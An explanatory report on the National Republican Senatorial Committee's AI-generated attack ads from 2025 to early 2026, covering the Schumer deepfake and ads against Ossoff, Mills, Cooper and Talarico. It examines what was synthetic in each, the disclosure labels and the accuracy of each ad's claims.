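# The National Republican Senatorial Committee's AI-generated attack ads before the Talarico deepfake of March 2026

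## The committee, the kinds of AI content and the order of events

The National Republican Senatorial Committee (NRSC) is the Republican Party's campaign organisation for elections to the United States Senate. It recruits and advises candidates, raises money for them, and pays for advertising in states where a seat might change hands. By September 2025, the NRSC was releasing attack ads in which artificial intelligence had produced some of the people, scenes, voices or likenesses. The best known, from 17 October 2025, appears to show Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, saying on camera a sentence he had given only to a print reporter. In a longer ad, released on 11 March 2026, an AI copy of James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for the Senate in Texas, reads out his old social media posts for more than a minute.

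Senator Tim Scott of South Carolina chaired the NRSC for the 2026 elections, after his Republican colleagues elected him in November 2024. The committee's press office spoke for the AI ads. Joanna Rodriguez, the communications director, defended them to reporters and on X. Two regional press secretaries supplied the quotations in many of the releases: Nick Puglia for North Carolina and Ohio, and Samantha Cantrell for Maine, Michigan and Texas. Releases that mention AI refer to "artificial intelligence software" and name no product. According to Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026), an NRSC spokesperson said that the committee was also using AI to analyse data and find new small donors.

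The targets were in states with contested Senate seats. Republicans held 53 of the 100 seats, so Democrats needed a net gain of four in November 2026 to take the majority. McKinnon (2026), in *New Ads Target Ossoff, Senate Democrats for Choosing Illegal Immigrants*, listed Ohio, Michigan, Alaska, Iowa, New Hampshire, North Carolina and Georgia as battlegrounds for an NRSC ad series that summer. Maine, where the Republican Susan Collins held the seat, was also contested, and Texas eventually was too, although no Democrat had won a Senate race there since 1988. By September 2026, Cappelletti, Beaumont and Jalonick (2026) said either party could win control of the chamber, with Democrats competing in states they had once seemed unable to win.

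Republicans had not yet chosen their Texas nominee when the Talarico ad appeared. Senator John Cornyn, whom the NRSC backed, still faced a runoff on 26 May against Ken Paxton, the state's attorney general (Washington Examiner, *Senate GOP uses James Talarico's words against him with deepfake attack ad*, 2026). Schumer was the only target whose seat was not on the ballot in 2026, so the ads about him were really aimed at his party.

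### What the terms cover

Reporters tend to call nearly everything in these ads a "deepfake", which obscures some differences that matter later in this report. The broadest term, synthetic media, covers any image, sound or video that AI generates, whether or not it depicts a real person. The dystopian scenes in a 2023 Republican National Committee ad are an example.

Deepfakes are a narrower category: AI-generated or AI-altered video, audio or images that realistically show a real person saying or doing something that no camera or microphone recorded. The AI Talarico is an example. An ad can be a deepfake even if it has a disclosure label (text in or beside the ad telling viewers that AI helped to make it). It can also be a deepfake if it quotes the person accurately, because the footage still shows an event that did not take place.

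One kind of deepfake is a recreated quotation, which shows a person saying words they really wrote or gave to a print reporter. Schumer's "Every day gets better for us" is the standard example. Another kind is an invented scene, which shows a real person doing something that never happened. *As Republicans embrace AI in campaigning, Democrats bet on a backlash* (Weigel, 2026) describes one from an NRSC clip, in which Roy Cooper, the former governor of North Carolina, poses outside a women's bathroom with a purple-haired bearded man.

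A synthetic performer, by contrast, does the job of a hired actor but depicts no real person, so nobody can complain that it copies their face. The two AI sportscasters who present the NRSC's "Team Ossoff" ad, which attacks Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia, are synthetic performers.

Some politicians make a similar distinction between words and scenes. Representative Julie Johnson, a Texas Democrat, wrote a bill to let candidates sue over "materially deceptive" AI ads. She told Weigel that she disliked AI ads with her face in them but had no huge problem with them. She did object to an AI image of her with Donald Trump and Kristi Noem, a meeting that never took place.

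Some ads fit more than one of these terms. In the transcript in the NRSC's release, the AI Talarico reads real posts, but between them he remarks "So true, so true" and "Should have been a preacher." CNN's Dale, in *Republicans release AI deepfake of James Talarico as phony videos proliferate*, found no evidence that the real Talarico had made such comments. That ad is therefore mostly recreated quotation, with some invented speech. Even a pure recreated quotation involves some invention, because somebody has to choose the speaker's expression, tone and setting. In the Schumer ad, for example, the NRSC added a grin to a quotation that came from print.

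### Precedents from 2023 and 2024

Other Republicans used AI-generated images in political attacks before the NRSC did. In April 2023, after Joe Biden announced that he would run again, the Republican National Committee, the party's national organisation, released AI-generated pictures of a disastrous second term, with a small disclaimer. That June the presidential campaign of Ron DeSantis, the governor of Florida, posted six images of Trump with Anthony Fauci, a leading government adviser during the pandemic. Three were real photographs from March 2020, and three were fakes that showed the two men embracing. Michigan Public (2023) credited the news agency AFP with first identifying the fakes. Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at Berkeley, called the mixture "particularly sneaky" because the real pictures lent credibility to the fake ones.

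The closest precedent for the Schumer ad came a month later. Never Back Down, a political action committee supporting DeSantis, used an AI voice to read aloud a post that Trump had only written. The group confirmed this to PolitiFact and said the ad would run in Iowa as part of a seven-figure purchase of airtime. Chris LaCivita, a senior adviser to Trump's campaign, called the ad a "desperate attempt" to deceive the public. The technique was more than two years old when the NRSC used it on Schumer and faked his face as well as his voice.

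In early 2024 a consultant working for Dean Phillips, a Democrat challenging Biden for the nomination, hired someone to imitate Biden's voice with AI for a robocall urging New Hampshire voters not to vote in the primary. Politico's Adam Wren, quoted in *'This Should Be Illegal'* (Prager, 2026), said an ad that year for Mike Braun, now governor of Indiana, used AI to fake scenes without disclosing it. Dale also listed the DeSantis images and the robocall as undisclosed AI fakes. Unlike the makers of those fakes, the NRSC habitually labels its deepfakes, however faintly.

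### The NRSC's ads in order

The table lists the NRSC items from March 2025 to 11 March 2026 that the committee or a news outlet said used AI. The last two rows are clips that journalists described in April 2026 without giving a release date, so they may have come out before or after the Talarico ad.

| Date | Target | What was synthetic | Labelled? |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025, day unknown | Not known | A music video | Not known |
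| Probably autumn 2025 | Roy Cooper, North Carolina | Part of the ad "Democrat's Favorite Shotgun Rider"; which part is unclear | AI notice in the release; on-screen label not known |
| October 2025, just before Mills entered the race | Janet Mills, Maine | Part of the ad "No Thanks, Janet"; which part is unclear | AI notice in the release; on-screen label not known |
| October 2025 or earlier | Democrats generally | A simulated group chat | Not known |
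| 17 October 2025 | Chuck Schumer | Schumer's face and voice, speaking a line from a print interview | Yes, on screen and in the release |
| About 5 December 2025 | Jon Ossoff, Georgia | Two sportscasters, and footage of immigrants facing charges or convictions for violent crimes | Yes, on screen and in the release |
| 11 March 2026 | James Talarico, Texas | Talarico's face and voice, reading real posts and adding invented remarks | Yes, on screen and in the release |
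| Unknown, before 9 April 2026 | Roy Cooper, North Carolina | Cooper posing outside a women's bathroom | Yes, with a joke |
| Unknown, before 14 April 2026 | Democratic Senate candidates in Michigan | An ad in the style of a video game | Not known |

Only the Schumer and Talarico ads have exact dates. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the Schumer ad was posted on X on 17 October. According to the public radio station WYSO (2025), the news site Punchbowl News had published the interview eight days earlier. The Washington Examiner reported the Talarico ad as an exclusive on 11 March.

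The Ossoff ad's release date of 5 December is a fairly safe inference from two sources. According to a column in the Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2025), Newsmax, a conservative outlet, covered the ad the day after its release. The Newsmax story, *NRSC Ad Accuses Sen. Jon Ossoff of Backing Violent Immigrants* (Thomas, 2025), is dated 6 December, the day of the college football championship game that the ad was meant to coincide with.

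The NRSC issued "No Thanks, Janet" "ahead of" Maine governor Janet Mills's entry into the race, which she announced on 14 October, so the ad dates from shortly before then. Wren mentioned the group-chat video as an existing example in October, after the Schumer ad, so it was out by then, but it is unclear how much earlier it appeared.

The NRSC's release for the Cooper ad about riding shotgun has no date, but late September or October 2025 fits best. In the release, Puglia referred to "weeks" of criticism of Cooper over a young woman's murder, apparently the killing of Iryna Zarutska on a Charlotte train in August 2025. The release also places the ad a week after Cooper's first in-person campaign event. It doesn't mention the partial government shutdown that began on 1 October, which the NRSC often raised that autumn. This might suggest September, but the omission is weak evidence because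 the Mills release from mid-October doesn't mention the shutdown either.

Several other NRSC ads may have used AI, but the table omits them because this is unconfirmed. The NRSC release for "The Janet Mills Collection", a mock fashion commercial probably from December 2025, has no AI notice, but that does not prove the ad was made without AI. AI use is also unconfirmed for two digital ads from Halloween 2025, one against the Democratic field in Michigan and one against Sherrod Brown in Ohio, and for an early 2026 spot about Brown's first run for office in 1974. The Michigan Halloween ad could conceivably be the video-game ad that Axios described, since both attack the state's Democratic Senate candidates, but no other evidence links them.

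This report also excludes a well-known deepfake of Ossoff, in which he appears to joke that he has only seen a farm on Instagram, because the NRSC did not make it. The Senate campaign of Mike Collins, a Georgia congressman, made the ad in November 2025.

### When the series began

Published accounts differ on when the NRSC's use of AI content began. Dale, writing in March 2026, called the Talarico ad the latest in a series of AI creations from the NRSC "in the past year", which taken literally would reach back to March 2025. The Washington news site NOTUS, reporting on the Schumer ad in October 2025, mentioned an AI music video that the NRSC had published the month before. Weigel dated the committee's "aggressive" use of AI to October. The Washington Times piece, an opinion column, treated the Schumer ad as the first use of the technology in political commercials.

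The debut claim is wrong. The Republican National Committee and Never Back Down had both used AI in attack ads in 2023, and the NRSC itself had released the music video and the Mills ad before the Schumer ad. The other accounts are compatible because they date different things. The earliest AI item that anyone has tied to the NRSC dates from September 2025. In October, the committee first showed a synthetic version of a national figure on screen, which drew wide attention. Dale's "past year" is best read loosely, since his article gives no example of an NRSC item from before the autumn.

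The Schumer ad was probably the committee's first deepfake, but there is slight doubt because of an earlier ad, "No Thanks, Janet". In its transcript, five unnamed speakers thank the governor sarcastically, and Mills has two lines, "I'll never raise taxes" and "Welcome home." Her lines may be ordinary archive clips, but the NRSC disclosed that AI had generated the ad "in part" without specifying which part. If AI produced either line, the NRSC's first deepfake of a named opponent came some days before the Schumer ad.

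No AI-made NRSC ad from March to August 2025 has come to light, but one could easily have gone unreported if it had a small audience and its release carried no AI notice. The committee's AI ads before the Schumer ad had drawn only a few thousand views each, according to NOTUS, and the music video is known only from a passing mention that doesn't give its title or target. The series therefore started no later than September 2025, and probably in that month.

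## Ads with invented people, songs and scenes

Little is known about the NRSC's September 2025 music video. NOTUS counted it among ads that used AI heavily, so the technology presumably did more than touch up a background. It is unclear whether the singer was an invented performer or a copy of a politician. If the singer was a copy of a Democrat, the video would replace the Schumer ad as the committee's first deepfake. No reply from a Democrat has surfaced, which is unsurprising given how few people saw the video.

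The simulated group chat is almost as poorly documented. In a passage that Common Dreams quoted, Politico's Adam Wren described it only as an ad "simulating a Democratic group chat". Such a chat needs no faces and perhaps no voices, and a designer could have made one years before generative AI. If the messages carried a named senator's name, they would be invented quotations rather than a comic sketch about imaginary Democrats, and on a phone screen they would look a lot like leaked texts.

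### Invented bystanders in North Carolina and Maine

For two other ads from that autumn the NRSC published full scripts, so it is easier to see what the synthetic people were for.

"Democrat's Favorite Shotgun Rider" rests on the joke that other people have always driven Roy Cooper around. In the NRSC transcript, a narrator recites his record while three minor characters get a line each. A diner patron says "Huh?", a waitress says "Don't let him in!" and a driver suggests trying "the other place". These characters are the parts of the ad most likely to be AI-generated. They give viewers the impression that ordinary North Carolinians can't stand Cooper, without asserting anything about him.

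The narrator makes all the ad's accusations, saying that Cooper raised taxes, released violent criminals, shut schools for over a year and "let men compete in women's sports". The last claim is apparently based on Cooper's veto of a bill to bar "biological males" from women's sports, which the NRSC cited in a later release. The committee made its harshest charges only in the text of its release for the ad, where it blamed Cooper for a hurricane response that "cost lives" and for policies that "led to" a young woman's murder.

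"No Thanks, Janet" uses the same device more often. A narrator lists what has gone wrong in Maine, and five unnamed people answer with variations on "Gee thanks, Janet." According to *'No Thanks, Janet!' NRSC Comes Out Swinging Against Janet Mills Bid*, an admiring report on the conservative site Townhall, the ad came out on 14 October, the day Mills announced her candidacy, so it probably preceded her announcement by hours at most.

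The same report contains the facts behind several of the narrator's lines, some of which exaggerate those facts. The narrator says Mills was "dodging her own" taxes. The debt was a lien of $178.91 for 2024 property taxes. Mills said she had paid in full, but Townhall found no public record that she had. The narrator also calls Maine's schools "dead last in the country". The article gives test results that were Maine's lowest since 1992 in three of four categories, but it does not compare Maine with other states.

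The claim about immigration is weaker still. The narrator says Mills "pushed to make Maine a sanctuary state for criminal illegal immigrants", but in the background notes to the same ad, the NRSC wrote only that she was "letting" Maine become one. According to Townhall, Mills allowed a bill limiting local cooperation with federal immigration authorities to become law without her signature. The site called this cowardly, a criticism that is hard to square with the ad's claim that she had pushed for the policy.

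Another inflated figure appeared in the NRSC's notes but not in the script. The NRSC wrote that Mills "forced" 55% of Maine's small businesses to close during the pandemic. The survey that Townhall quoted found that about 55% had closed, but it attributed nearly two thirds of those closures to state and federal safety mandates together. By that count, mandates closed a little over a third of small businesses, and some of those were responding to federal rules.

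The ad has some real problems, including the narrator's loose claims, but the five synthetic Mainers (if they are synthetic) aren't among them. Hired actors could have said "Thanks, Janet" just as sarcastically. Neither the release nor Townhall's report includes a response from Mills.

### "Team Ossoff"

The NRSC first targeted Jon Ossoff at Halloween, with an ad that blamed him for the shutdown. In the NRSC's transcript, Schumer says "It gets better for us." This is almost identical to what he was quoted as saying in print, so the committee may have reused its synthetic Schumer, although he could also have said something similar on camera.

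In the December ad, two sportscasters sit in front of an immigration detention facility instead of a football field. A column in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution said they "look perfectly real to the naked eye". "Let's meet the illegals on Team Ossoff," says one. AI-generated videos then introduce the players, who are immigrants recently charged with or convicted of violent crimes. The University of Georgia was playing in that weekend's championship game, and one of the crimes had happened on its campus.

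Thomas identified two of the men. Jose Antonio Ibarra murdered Laken Riley, a 22-year-old nursing student, while she was jogging. A judge found him guilty in November 2024, and he is serving life without parole. The other man faces felony murder and other charges over the March 2025 killing of Camillia Williams, a 52-year-old from Marietta. Thomas reported no verdict in that case.

The sportscasters are invented, but the men on the "team" are real, so the AI videos of them are deepfakes even though neither man is the politician under attack. The clips may be little more than animated police photographs, since the column does not describe what the men do in them. Even so, they appear where a viewer would expect news footage.

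The columnist wrote that the sportscasters "wrongly" say Ossoff wants these men on his team, and his voting record supports her on the literal point. The Washington Examiner's *Jon Ossoff hit on border security in new ad* noted that he supported the Laken Riley Act. That federal law, named after Ibarra's victim, requires the authorities to hold illegal immigrants charged with or convicted of theft-related offences until deportation.

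The NRSC's answer, as The Daily Signal's *New NRSC Ad Hits Ossoff’s ‘Pro-Crime’ Record* (2026) reported, was that Ossoff had opposed the bill at first and changed his position later. That may be a fair complaint about opportunism, but in making it the NRSC concedes that he ended up supporting the law. When the sportscaster ad came out, Joanna Rodriguez argued more broadly that Ossoff was doing "everything he can" to obstruct Trump's efforts to deport violent offenders. "Everything" can't be right either, given that vote. A milder version would be an ordinary political argument: Ossoff supported one enforcement law but resisted other measures, and the overall effect was to make deportation harder. Voters could judge that argument by his record, unlike the idea that he wants a murderer on his team, which nobody seriously thinks is true.

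Thomas's story has no comment from Ossoff. His campaign responded to the deepfake that Mike Collins had released the month before, telling Axios that "Georgians don't take well to people who lie to them." That ad may have been easier to answer because it showed Ossoff saying things he hadn't said.

### The "estrogen kit" and the bathroom clip

Earlier NRSC ads had used invented people, but "The Janet Mills Collection", which was out by 22 December 2025, showed Maine Governor Janet Mills in invented scenes. The release has no AI notice, but LGBTQ Nation's *Republicans make deepfake AI video of Democrat* and *AI-Driven Attack Ad Puts Maine Governor Janet Mills at Center* (Harikrishnan, 2025) both identified the footage as AI-generated, and the committee probably could not have obtained it any other way. The two accounts may not be independent. Harikrishnan's article, published on the small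 technology site TechStory, attributes objections to unnamed critics and analysts, so it is more useful for its description of the scenes than for its account of the reaction.

The ad imitates a 1990s infomercial. A boy outruns several girls in a track race while a synthetic Mills holds the stopwatch. In a clothing shop, she hands a young child a box of syringes, which the narrator calls a "No-Parent-Permission-Required Estrogen Kit". An even younger child injects himself. Finally, the synthetic Mills drinks champagne in a hospital, wearing a fur coat, as the narrator introduces the "Family Enrichment Ensemble".

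Each scene is based on something real, some more loosely than others. Mills supports letting transgender girls compete in girls' sports. Harikrishnan objected that she has never endorsed letting boys do so, and that the ad treats transgender girls and boys as the same. Republicans who describe transgender girls as "biological males" would reply that this is their point. That dispute is mostly about what sex and gender are, and it would exist without the AI-generated race. The stopwatch is invented, but it adds little to the accusation.

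The syringes refer to a law Mills signed that, according to the NRSC release, lets minors take estrogen without their parents' knowledge. The reports the committee linked to, as Harikrishnan summarised them, concern older teenagers who can get certain health services without parental consent in limited cases. Lack of consent doesn't mean lack of knowledge, because a parent can know about a treatment without being able to veto it. The ad departs much further from the reports on age. The narrator says "minors", which includes 17-year-olds, but the pictures show a small child, and doctors do not prescribe hormone therapy to very young children. A viewer who took the scene at face value would wrongly believe that young children can get estrogen, though the narrator never quite says so.

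The NRSC could have made a popular argument without this invented material. PBS cited Pew Research Center data showing that 56% of Americans supported banning transition-related medical care for minors. An ad showing a 17-year-old and a doctor would have illustrated the law's actual subject, though it would presumably have been less shocking.

The fur coat refers to the committee's claim that Mills's family profits from these treatments. Its evidence is that her sister Dora is chief health improvement officer at MaineHealth, which the NRSC calls the state's largest provider of them. Townhall added that MaineHealth had been a top donor to Mills's 2022 campaign, and that one of its hospitals had submitted insurance claims worth tens of thousands of dollars for 244 prescriptions. That is not much money for a hospital group, and nothing links it to Dora's pay. A reader could reasonably raise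 a conflict of interest, but the scene of champagne in a hospital ward implies something closer to corruption.

LGBTQ Nation responded to the syringe scene by writing, "They couldn't use real video because that never happened." Harikrishnan quoted no response from Mills.

The Cooper bathroom clip probably came out after the Talarico ad. The NRSC announced an ad on this subject on 30 March 2026, the ninth anniversary of Cooper signing the repeal of House Bill 2, North Carolina's law on transgender people and public bathrooms. This ad is likely the clip that Weigel described, but that is not certain, because its transcript consists of Cooper's own criticisms of the law and doesn't mention AI. The clip's AI notice read "AI Slop, obviously Roy Cooper has much tinier hands."

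The video-game ad against Michigan's Democratic Senate candidates is even harder to place, and Axios did not describe what the candidates do in it.

Cooper and the Michigan candidates may have said nothing about either one. Weigel observed that Democrats eventually stopped complaining about such ads.

### Actors, cartoons, satire and claims of fact

The best case for these ads starts from the fact that American campaigns hired actors for decades before anyone could generate one. Viewers who see an anxious couple at a kitchen table understand that the scene is staged to illustrate the campaign's argument. If a real actor may play a disappointed voter, it is hard to see why a synthetic one may not, particularly when the synthetic one costs less. The NRSC itself appealed to theatre when it had a narrator introduce the Talarico ad as a "dramatic reading".

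Chilson made this argument more generally in Senate testimony, saying that AI carries risks for political speech, but that the risks are not new and existing laws that apply to any technology can deal with attempts to manipulate elections. Chilson also argued that lawmakers should not use AI as an excuse to restrict what campaigns may say. A group supporting Chris Carr, a candidate for governor of Georgia, used two AI "actors" in an ad against a rival without disclosing them. Its spokesman made the point more bluntly, telling critics that "What's real are the facts."

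The defence is pretty good for "Team Ossoff". No broadcaster presents detainees as a football roster, so viewers can recognise the conceit within seconds. Ibarra's conviction and the charges against the other man are real, and "team" is a figure of speech for the people whom Ossoff's votes supposedly protect. Politicians have called each other soft on crime for generations without being expected to prove that their opponents approve of it. The NRSC also labelled the ad.

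Most of this defense holds for the sportscasters, but it is much weaker for the rest of the ad. "What's real are the facts" works only if the facts in the ad are the ones in dispute, and nobody disputes that Ibarra is a murderer. The disputed claim is about Ossoff, and the facts point against it. A defender can reply that the claim was an exaggeration, not meant literally, but then it can't also be one of the real facts that excused the use of AI.

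"Team Ossoff" would have been just as unfair to Ossoff with two human presenters, so the AI isn't to blame for that. The AI does make a difference for the detainees. Video of them generated by AI is a reconstruction, as it would be with actors, but it looks like a record, such as court footage. This matters most for the man awaiting trial, who faces a jury. Dramatisation has traditionally enjoyed a lot of latitude in politics because its targets are powerful people who can hit back, but he is not a politician and has no press office.

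Chilson's argument doesn't really address this objection, because it is about what the law should permit, and an ad that deserves legal protection can still mislead people.

The estrogen kit fares worse under the same substitution. If an actress in a grey wig handed over the syringes, the scene would be a crude sketch about Janet Mills. With the synthetic Mills, viewers see what looks like the governor handing them over. The child's age appears only in the picture, so the false part of the claim is entirely visual. It is hard to call this a dramatisation, because a dramatisation has to be based on something real, and no law or event in Maine involved giving hormones to a small child.

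Cartoons are easier to judge because viewers are unlikely to mistake them for footage. In the Texas primary, Ken Paxton ran an ad in which John Cornyn dances with the Democratic congresswoman Jasmine Crockett, whom Cornyn had reportedly called his "dance partner". The Texas Tribune (2026) pointed to the unnatural movements and faceless people in the background and concluded that the ad "clearly looks like animation". Crockett's campaign did not address the animation and instead defended her record of working with Republicans, which suggests that it understood the ad's message. The Michigan ad may also count as a cartoon if its video-game style extends to the candidates' faces.

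An ad doesn't have to look like a cartoon to be harmless, because realism does damage only when the false belief it creates would matter to a vote. Cornyn's own campaign used fake clips of a rival, Wesley Hunt, holding a Pomeranian to call him a "show dog". Dale reported that the ad carried no AI disclosure. A viewer fooled by the clips would believe that Hunt had once held a small dog, which has little bearing on a vote. Jackson's *Questions over AI campaign parodies rise as regulations struggle to control it* describes a viral ad showing Spencer Pratt as Batman, which doesn't misinform anyone about the Los Angeles mayoral race either.

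Satire is the easiest of these categories to stretch, and campaigns know it. New York requires a notice on AI-manipulated political media but exempts "satire or parody". According to 404 Media, Bruce Blakeman, whose campaign video used AI, seemed to be relying on that exemption when he said that people "like satire" and that American politics had used it for 250 years. He is right about the history, but a satirist usually exaggerates something the target believes, and the audience has to know roughly where the belief stops and the exaggeration starts.

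An absurd setting does less to keep viewers from being misled than one might expect. After the Talarico ad, a conservative group called Citizens for Sanity dressed an AI Talarico like Julie Andrews in *The Sound of Music* and had him sing about "girls dosed with hormones" as one of his favourite things. PolitiFact pointed out that Talarico looked lifelike although the events were unreal. Hardly anyone will believe that he filmed a musical number in a dress, but viewers may well believe that he wants girls dosed with hormones, because the lyric reads as a real accusation even though the costume is a joke.

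The notice on the Cooper clip has a similar weakness. Viewers can learn from its joke about tiny hands that the man outside the bathroom isn't really Cooper, and the joke is more memorable than small grey type, but they learn nothing about his position on House Bill 2. The NRSC had Cooper's own words on the bill and used them on 30 March, but it had nothing comparable for the syringes.

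## The Schumer ad and the defence that the words were real

The Schumer ad, unlike the estrogen kit, was based on something Schumer had actually said. The NRSC has used that fact to defend the ad ever since.

The committee posted the 30-second video on X and YouTube on Friday 17 October 2025, the seventeenth day of the government shutdown. It opens on a synthetic Schumer, whom NOTUS described as harshly lit and standing in the Senate halls. He looks into the camera and says, "Every day gets better for us." A heavy blur hides most of the background, and Gizmodo's *A GOP Account Posted a Chuck Schumer Deepfake* likened the shot to a hastily animated stock photo.

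A narrator says that Schumer "thinks playing with American's livelihoods is just a game", then introduces his answer to a question about the shutdown. The synthetic Schumer repeats the line. According to The Daily Beast's *GOP Rolls Out ‘Hard to Watch’ Ad of AI-Generated Dem*, the camera then closes in on his face. Washington Times columnist Dean Karayanis (2025) compared the grin that spreads across it to the Cheshire Cat's.

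The narrator asks, "Really Chuck, how's that?" and the ad switches to real footage. In the NRSC's published transcript, one reporter mentions military families standing in line, and another mentions control towers shutting down. Karoline Leavitt, the White House press secretary, says that food assistance for low-income women and children will lapse. James Blair, the White House deputy chief of staff, says the pain "is going to increase on the American people." Senator Ted Cruz of Texas immediately follows with "Cause they want free, government-provided healthcare for illegal aliens." The ad then returns to a grinning close-up of the synthetic Schumer, while the narrator says that the shutdown is making things worse "and Democrats love it."

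Without the shots of Schumer, this would be a conventional attack ad. Its most doubtful factual claim, about free care for illegal immigrants, is in the real footage. News reports at the time described the Democrats' main demand as an extension of subsidies for health insurance bought under Obamacare. The editing, which also didn't need AI, makes Cruz appear to finish Blair's sentence, although the two men probably spoke on different occasions.

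### The rest of the answer

Schumer spoke to Punchbowl News in his Capitol office on Wednesday 8 October. Its article, *Why Schumer thinks Dems have momentum*, came out the next morning and portrayed him as extremely bullish about his shutdown strategy. The six words that the NRSC used come first in his quoted answer, followed by his reason. He said Democrats had thought about the fight long in advance, knew that health care "would be the focal point" on 30 September, and prepared for it. After an ellipsis inserted by Punchbowl, the quotation continues with his summary of the Republicans' theory of the shutdown: "threaten us, bamboozle us, and we would submit in a day or two."

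So by "us" Schumer meant the Democrats, whose position in the argument he thought was getting better each day. He made the same point again later in the interview. He called the shutdown "still a hard fight", which the reporters took as acknowledging the pain it was causing, and added that "every day we're getting better and better as the message sinks in". A news report in The Washington Times (2025), a conservative newspaper, likewise concluded that his full comments concerned the messaging and policy fight behind the shutdown, "not its impact."

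Republican leaders read the six words much more harshly, and the ad dramatizes their reading. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that Schumer was "bragging about the cost" to the American people. House Majority Leader Steve Scalise suggested that Schumer measured a good day by how much suffering he could impose on others.

A fairer complaint would have been that Schumer had noticed other people's hardship was hurting his opponent. The interview has better evidence for this than the line in the ad. Schumer also told Punchbowl that, on the data he had seen, voters blamed Trump for "even the pain that's caused". Noticing this isn't the same as enjoying the hardship, but the remark is uncomfortable to read, and the NRSC could have quoted it without inventing anything.

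John Thune, the Senate majority leader, came close to this fairer complaint in a floor speech that Senator John Thune's office (2025) published that month. He quoted the six words, asked "better for who?" and answered on Schumer's behalf, "because you think you're winning politically?" He then listed air traffic controllers, troops and other workers for whom things were not getting better. Thune's attack was harsh, but he had Schumer's meaning about right. Two weeks after the interview, *Inside the caucus*, by the Punchbowl News reporters who had obtained the quotation, described the Republican case in similar terms, as a charge that Schumer was focused on scoring political points while Americans suffered.

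Clipping quotations is an old practice, and it can do plenty of damage even with genuine footage. Karayanis gave the example of a 1995 ad by the AFL-CIO, the American trade union federation, against Newt Gingrich, then Speaker of the House. An elderly person praised Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, before the ad cut to Gingrich saying that "it's going to wither on the vine". Gingrich was talking about the agency that administered Medicare, not Medicare itself. The NRSC's cut was milder, because Schumer did think that the shutdown was going well for his side. Karayanis judged that the quotation illustrated Schumer's strategy even without the context, which seems right for the six words alone.

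### The argument from "own words"

Joanna Rodriguez, the NRSC's communications director, defended the ad in statements to several outlets and in the release. She never set her case out as a formal argument, but it amounts to this:

1. Schumer said the words.
2. The video only visualises them.
3. The ad tells viewers that its makers used AI.
4. So nobody is deceived.

"These are Chuck Schumer's own words," she told NPR, in a report WUFT carried as *A GOP attack ad deepfakes Chuck Schumer with AI* (2025). The committee used the word "visualizing" in its release. Whether viewers saw the AI label depends mostly on its size and position, which is a separate matter from what the video shows them.

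Rodriguez also posted on X that AI was not going anywhere and that people could "Adapt & win or pearl clutch & lose." This became the most quoted part of her response, but it does not support the argument above, because a campaign technique can be both inevitable and misleading.

Never Back Down had used the same defence two years earlier, in 2023, when it told PolitiFact that its AI reading of Trump's post used technology "to give voice to Donald Trump’s words".

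Schumer did say the words, and his side never contested it. His office did not answer NPR or The Daily Beast, and it referred NOTUS to the Democrats' Senate campaign committee, which didn't immediately respond either. The defence has some merit, because viewers who took the clip for a real recording would still be right that Schumer had said the sentence. Mike Collins's deepfake of Ossoff used invented words, so viewers who took it for real would also be wrong about what Ossoff had said. Collins could not use the NRSC's defence, and according to Axios he didn't try. He said that his team was "doing it just like the White House."

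The claim that the video only visualises the words is much harder to accept. Punchbowl published text, with no audio or video, so the public has no record of how Schumer sounded. The reporters' description of him as bullish supports a confident tone, but not much more. The NRSC had to make up the rest, and its choices all push in one direction:

- It moved him from his office to a hallway and had him address the camera. A remark to political reporters about strategy became a message to the public.
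- It had him say the line twice. The second time, he seems to be responding to the charge that he treats people's livelihoods as a game, so an assessment of the Democrats' position turns into a taunt.
- It gave him a voice, and with it a tone that no published source records.
- It gave him the grin.

The grin matters most because the NRSC showed it while the narrator was saying that Democrats "love" what the shutdown is doing to the country. The Associated Press, in a report carried by Newsday (2025), called this closing close-up "artistic license" and contrasted it with the committee's suggestion that it was merely visualising Schumer's words. Those six words don't establish the narrator's claim, and the rest of the interview suggests otherwise. The grin, which the NRSC created, is the only thing in the ad that seems to confirm the claim.

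Rodriguez more or less conceded this. She told NPR that the video was a way for voters "to see and hear how proud he is of his shutdown." But Schumer's opponents generated the face in the video, so voters can see only how proud the NRSC thinks he is. A narrator could legitimately express that opinion in the narrator's own voice.

She also said that Schumer "wishes people didn't know he said this". That is doubtful, since he said something very similar on the Senate floor the day the interview appeared. He told the chamber that the case for fixing health care and ending the shutdown was getting "better and better, stronger and stronger" as families opened letters about their rising insurance premiums. In the same remarks he talked about workers missing paychecks and called for the shutdown to end as soon as possible. He presumably did mind people hearing the line without the reason for it.

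### Farid's photograph, and the reporters' slope

Hany Farid, the Berkeley forensics expert, accepted that the quotation was real but still thought the NRSC had crossed a line. He told NPR that the committee could have shown a picture of Schumer with the words over it, "as is often done." In his view, nobody could reasonably argue that a deepfake was the same thing.

Senate Republicans had already used the quotation as plain text. Soon after the interview appeared, the Senate Republican Leader's office published *AS DEMOCRATS’ GOVERNMENT SHUTDOWN DRAGS ON, LEADER SCHUMER AND PROGRESSIVES CELEBRATE* (2025), which put the six words at the top of the page, named Punchbowl as the source, and included Schumer's sentence about preparing for a fight over health care. The headline is about as hostile as the ad, but readers of the page could see where the quotation came from and what Schumer said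 next, and they would not be misled about how he looked when he said it.

Farid's suggestion is awkward for the NRSC. If the deepfake conveyed only the quotation, a caption would have been enough, and if it was more persuasive than a caption, something besides Schumer's words made it so. Karayanis thought it was more persuasive. He wrote that a traditional ad would have had somebody read the quotation aloud, but that the AI version "has far greater impact."

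The committee can reasonably answer that the video worked by drawing attention, not by creating false belief. It later told NOTUS that the ad had brought a print quotation to a far larger audience than Punchbowl's subscribers, at no cost. People do stop scrolling for a moving face, and an ad can be more effective because more people watch it. That explains why the NRSC wanted a video, but not why the video needed a realistic Schumer, since an animated cartoon of him would also have had a moving face.

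Reporters at right-leaning outlets were also uneasy, more about what campaigns would do next than about the quotation itself. Jon Levine of the Washington Free Beacon noted that the ad disclosed its use of AI, but wrote that "we are at the doorstep of a terrifying new world." Ramsey Touchberry of the Washington Examiner said he had never before seen the NRSC go as far as a fake video of an opponent, and called it "a slippery slope". Leeman reported in *Senate Republicans Shredded for Posting Bizarre AI-Generated Video of Schumer* that members of the media were especially taken aback because the quotation was already on the record.

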